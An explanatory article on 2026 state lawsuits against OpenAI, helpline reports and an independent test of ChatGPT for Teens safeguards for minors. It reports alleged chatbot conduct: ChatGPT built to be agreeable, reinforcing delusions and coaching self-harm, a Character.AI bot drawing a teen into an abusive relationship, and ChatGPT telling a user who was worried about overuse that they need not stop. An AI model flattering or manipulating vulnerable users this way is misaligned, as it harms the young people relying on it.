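On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the technology newsletter Platformer, Florida sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI knowingly released an unsafe product.

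OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It said no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

These are still allegations. The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws, so the cases will depend partly on whether OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT is. A state could win that argument without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

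Families have also sued. In one of the best-known cases, a Florida mother alleged that a Character.AI chatbot drew her 14-year-old son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, announced bankruptcy in October 2026 after suits over the deaths of underage users. The bankruptcy doesn't establish that the chatbots caused those deaths.

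The dozens of private suits against OpenAI don't show how common harm is. They are few compared with ChatGPT's more than a billion weekly users, but they leave out families who never found the conversations or couldn't face a court case. Suicide also usually has several causes, and the same messages may be evidence of a chatbot's influence or of a crisis already under way.

Lawsuits are even less likely to reveal delays in getting help, since a teenager who sees a psychologist six months too late is unlikely to appear in any court record. Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* (2025) cites experts who say a chatbot can delay real help even if it does no direct harm. Some Czech adults told PAQ Research that this had happened to them.

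### Young people whom chatbots send to a helpline

Helplines hear about some of the good outcomes that don't appear in lawsuits. In March 2026, Better Internet for Kids published reports from European helplines, and Estonia's helpline said more callers were coming to it through AI tools, especially ChatGPT. The report doesn't give a number, and some of the increase may reflect more people using ChatGPT. Still, it shows that confiding in a chatbot can lead someone to talk to a person.

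The German helpline was seeing more cases involving AI. Young people told it that they talked to AI because they had nobody else, and that they didn't think their cases were important. Some young people also use AI to write their messages to helplines. Counsellors often have only the wording to judge a child's age and how much the child will understand, and polished messages make that harder.

The Czech children's helpline Linka bezpečí would be well placed to count such cases. Its counsellors could ask callers whether they had talked to a chatbot first and what it had advised, then record both harmful advice and useful referrals.

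### Whether the safeguards for minors work

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began estimating users' ages in January 2026. On 18 August 2026 it began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens worldwide, a set of extra protections for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Meta has added alerts for parents when teenagers discuss suicide or self-harm with its chatbot (Sobotka, 2026, *Meta upozorní rodiče pokud si děti budou povídat s jejím AI chatbotem*).

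The most detailed independent test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute, part of Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after. Psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a referral to help.

| Replies to those 201 prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
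| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Named a hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The second-to-last row changed by only about six replies, which is too few to mean much. The fall in hotline referrals is more convincing. Much of it came from prompts about depression, where the share of replies with a referral dropped from 63 to 3 per cent, while for suicide and self-harm it fell from 88 to 77 per cent. Replies also contained far fewer questions, such as whether the teenager was safe at that moment.

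But the reviewers judged much of ChatGPT's advice clinically sound, and the chatbot generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage settings may not have caused all the differences.

Parental alerts performed poorly in a test that OpenAI disputes. Testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. OpenAI says alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company thinks most of the testing may have happened too early. The institute replied that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than that.

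The testers did get four alerts on accounts they had used for weeks. The institute concluded that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations, but those accounts had also been linked for weeks, so OpenAI's explanation fits that part of the evidence too. Before the launch, one alert came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after. The two alerts after the launch came within an hour.

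Even a perfect alert would reach only parents who had linked their account to their child's. It could also make things worse if the parent is the problem. For example, one of the testers' fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father.

Protections also fail if a teenager gives a false age. For a week, testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 messages on topics such as middle school and puberty, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version.

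Reminders that a chatbot isn't a person may have less effect than intended. The Czech children's crisis centre ditekrize.cz sensibly includes "AI is not a friend" among the rules for children in its *Desatero bezpečného používání AI* (2026). But *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an article on the regulation of companion chatbots, argues that knowing a chatbot is artificial doesn't reliably remove its emotional influence on someone in distress. ChatGPT's replies can also undermine the message. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to it too much, ChatGPT took the friends' concern seriously but added that the tester didn't have to stop.

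The most promising results came from services with human oversight. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps. It rates Wysa, a popular app without human oversight, an "unacceptable" risk. In simulated crises on two apps designed for schools, Alongside and Sonar, a trained person was on the phone with the teenager's guardian within 15 minutes.

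Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests, and campaigns on children's safety, so it has interests on both sides. Its findings on the school apps are about speed, and don't show whether pupils who used them were better off months later. A Czech version would need trained staff who speak Czech and can respond at night.
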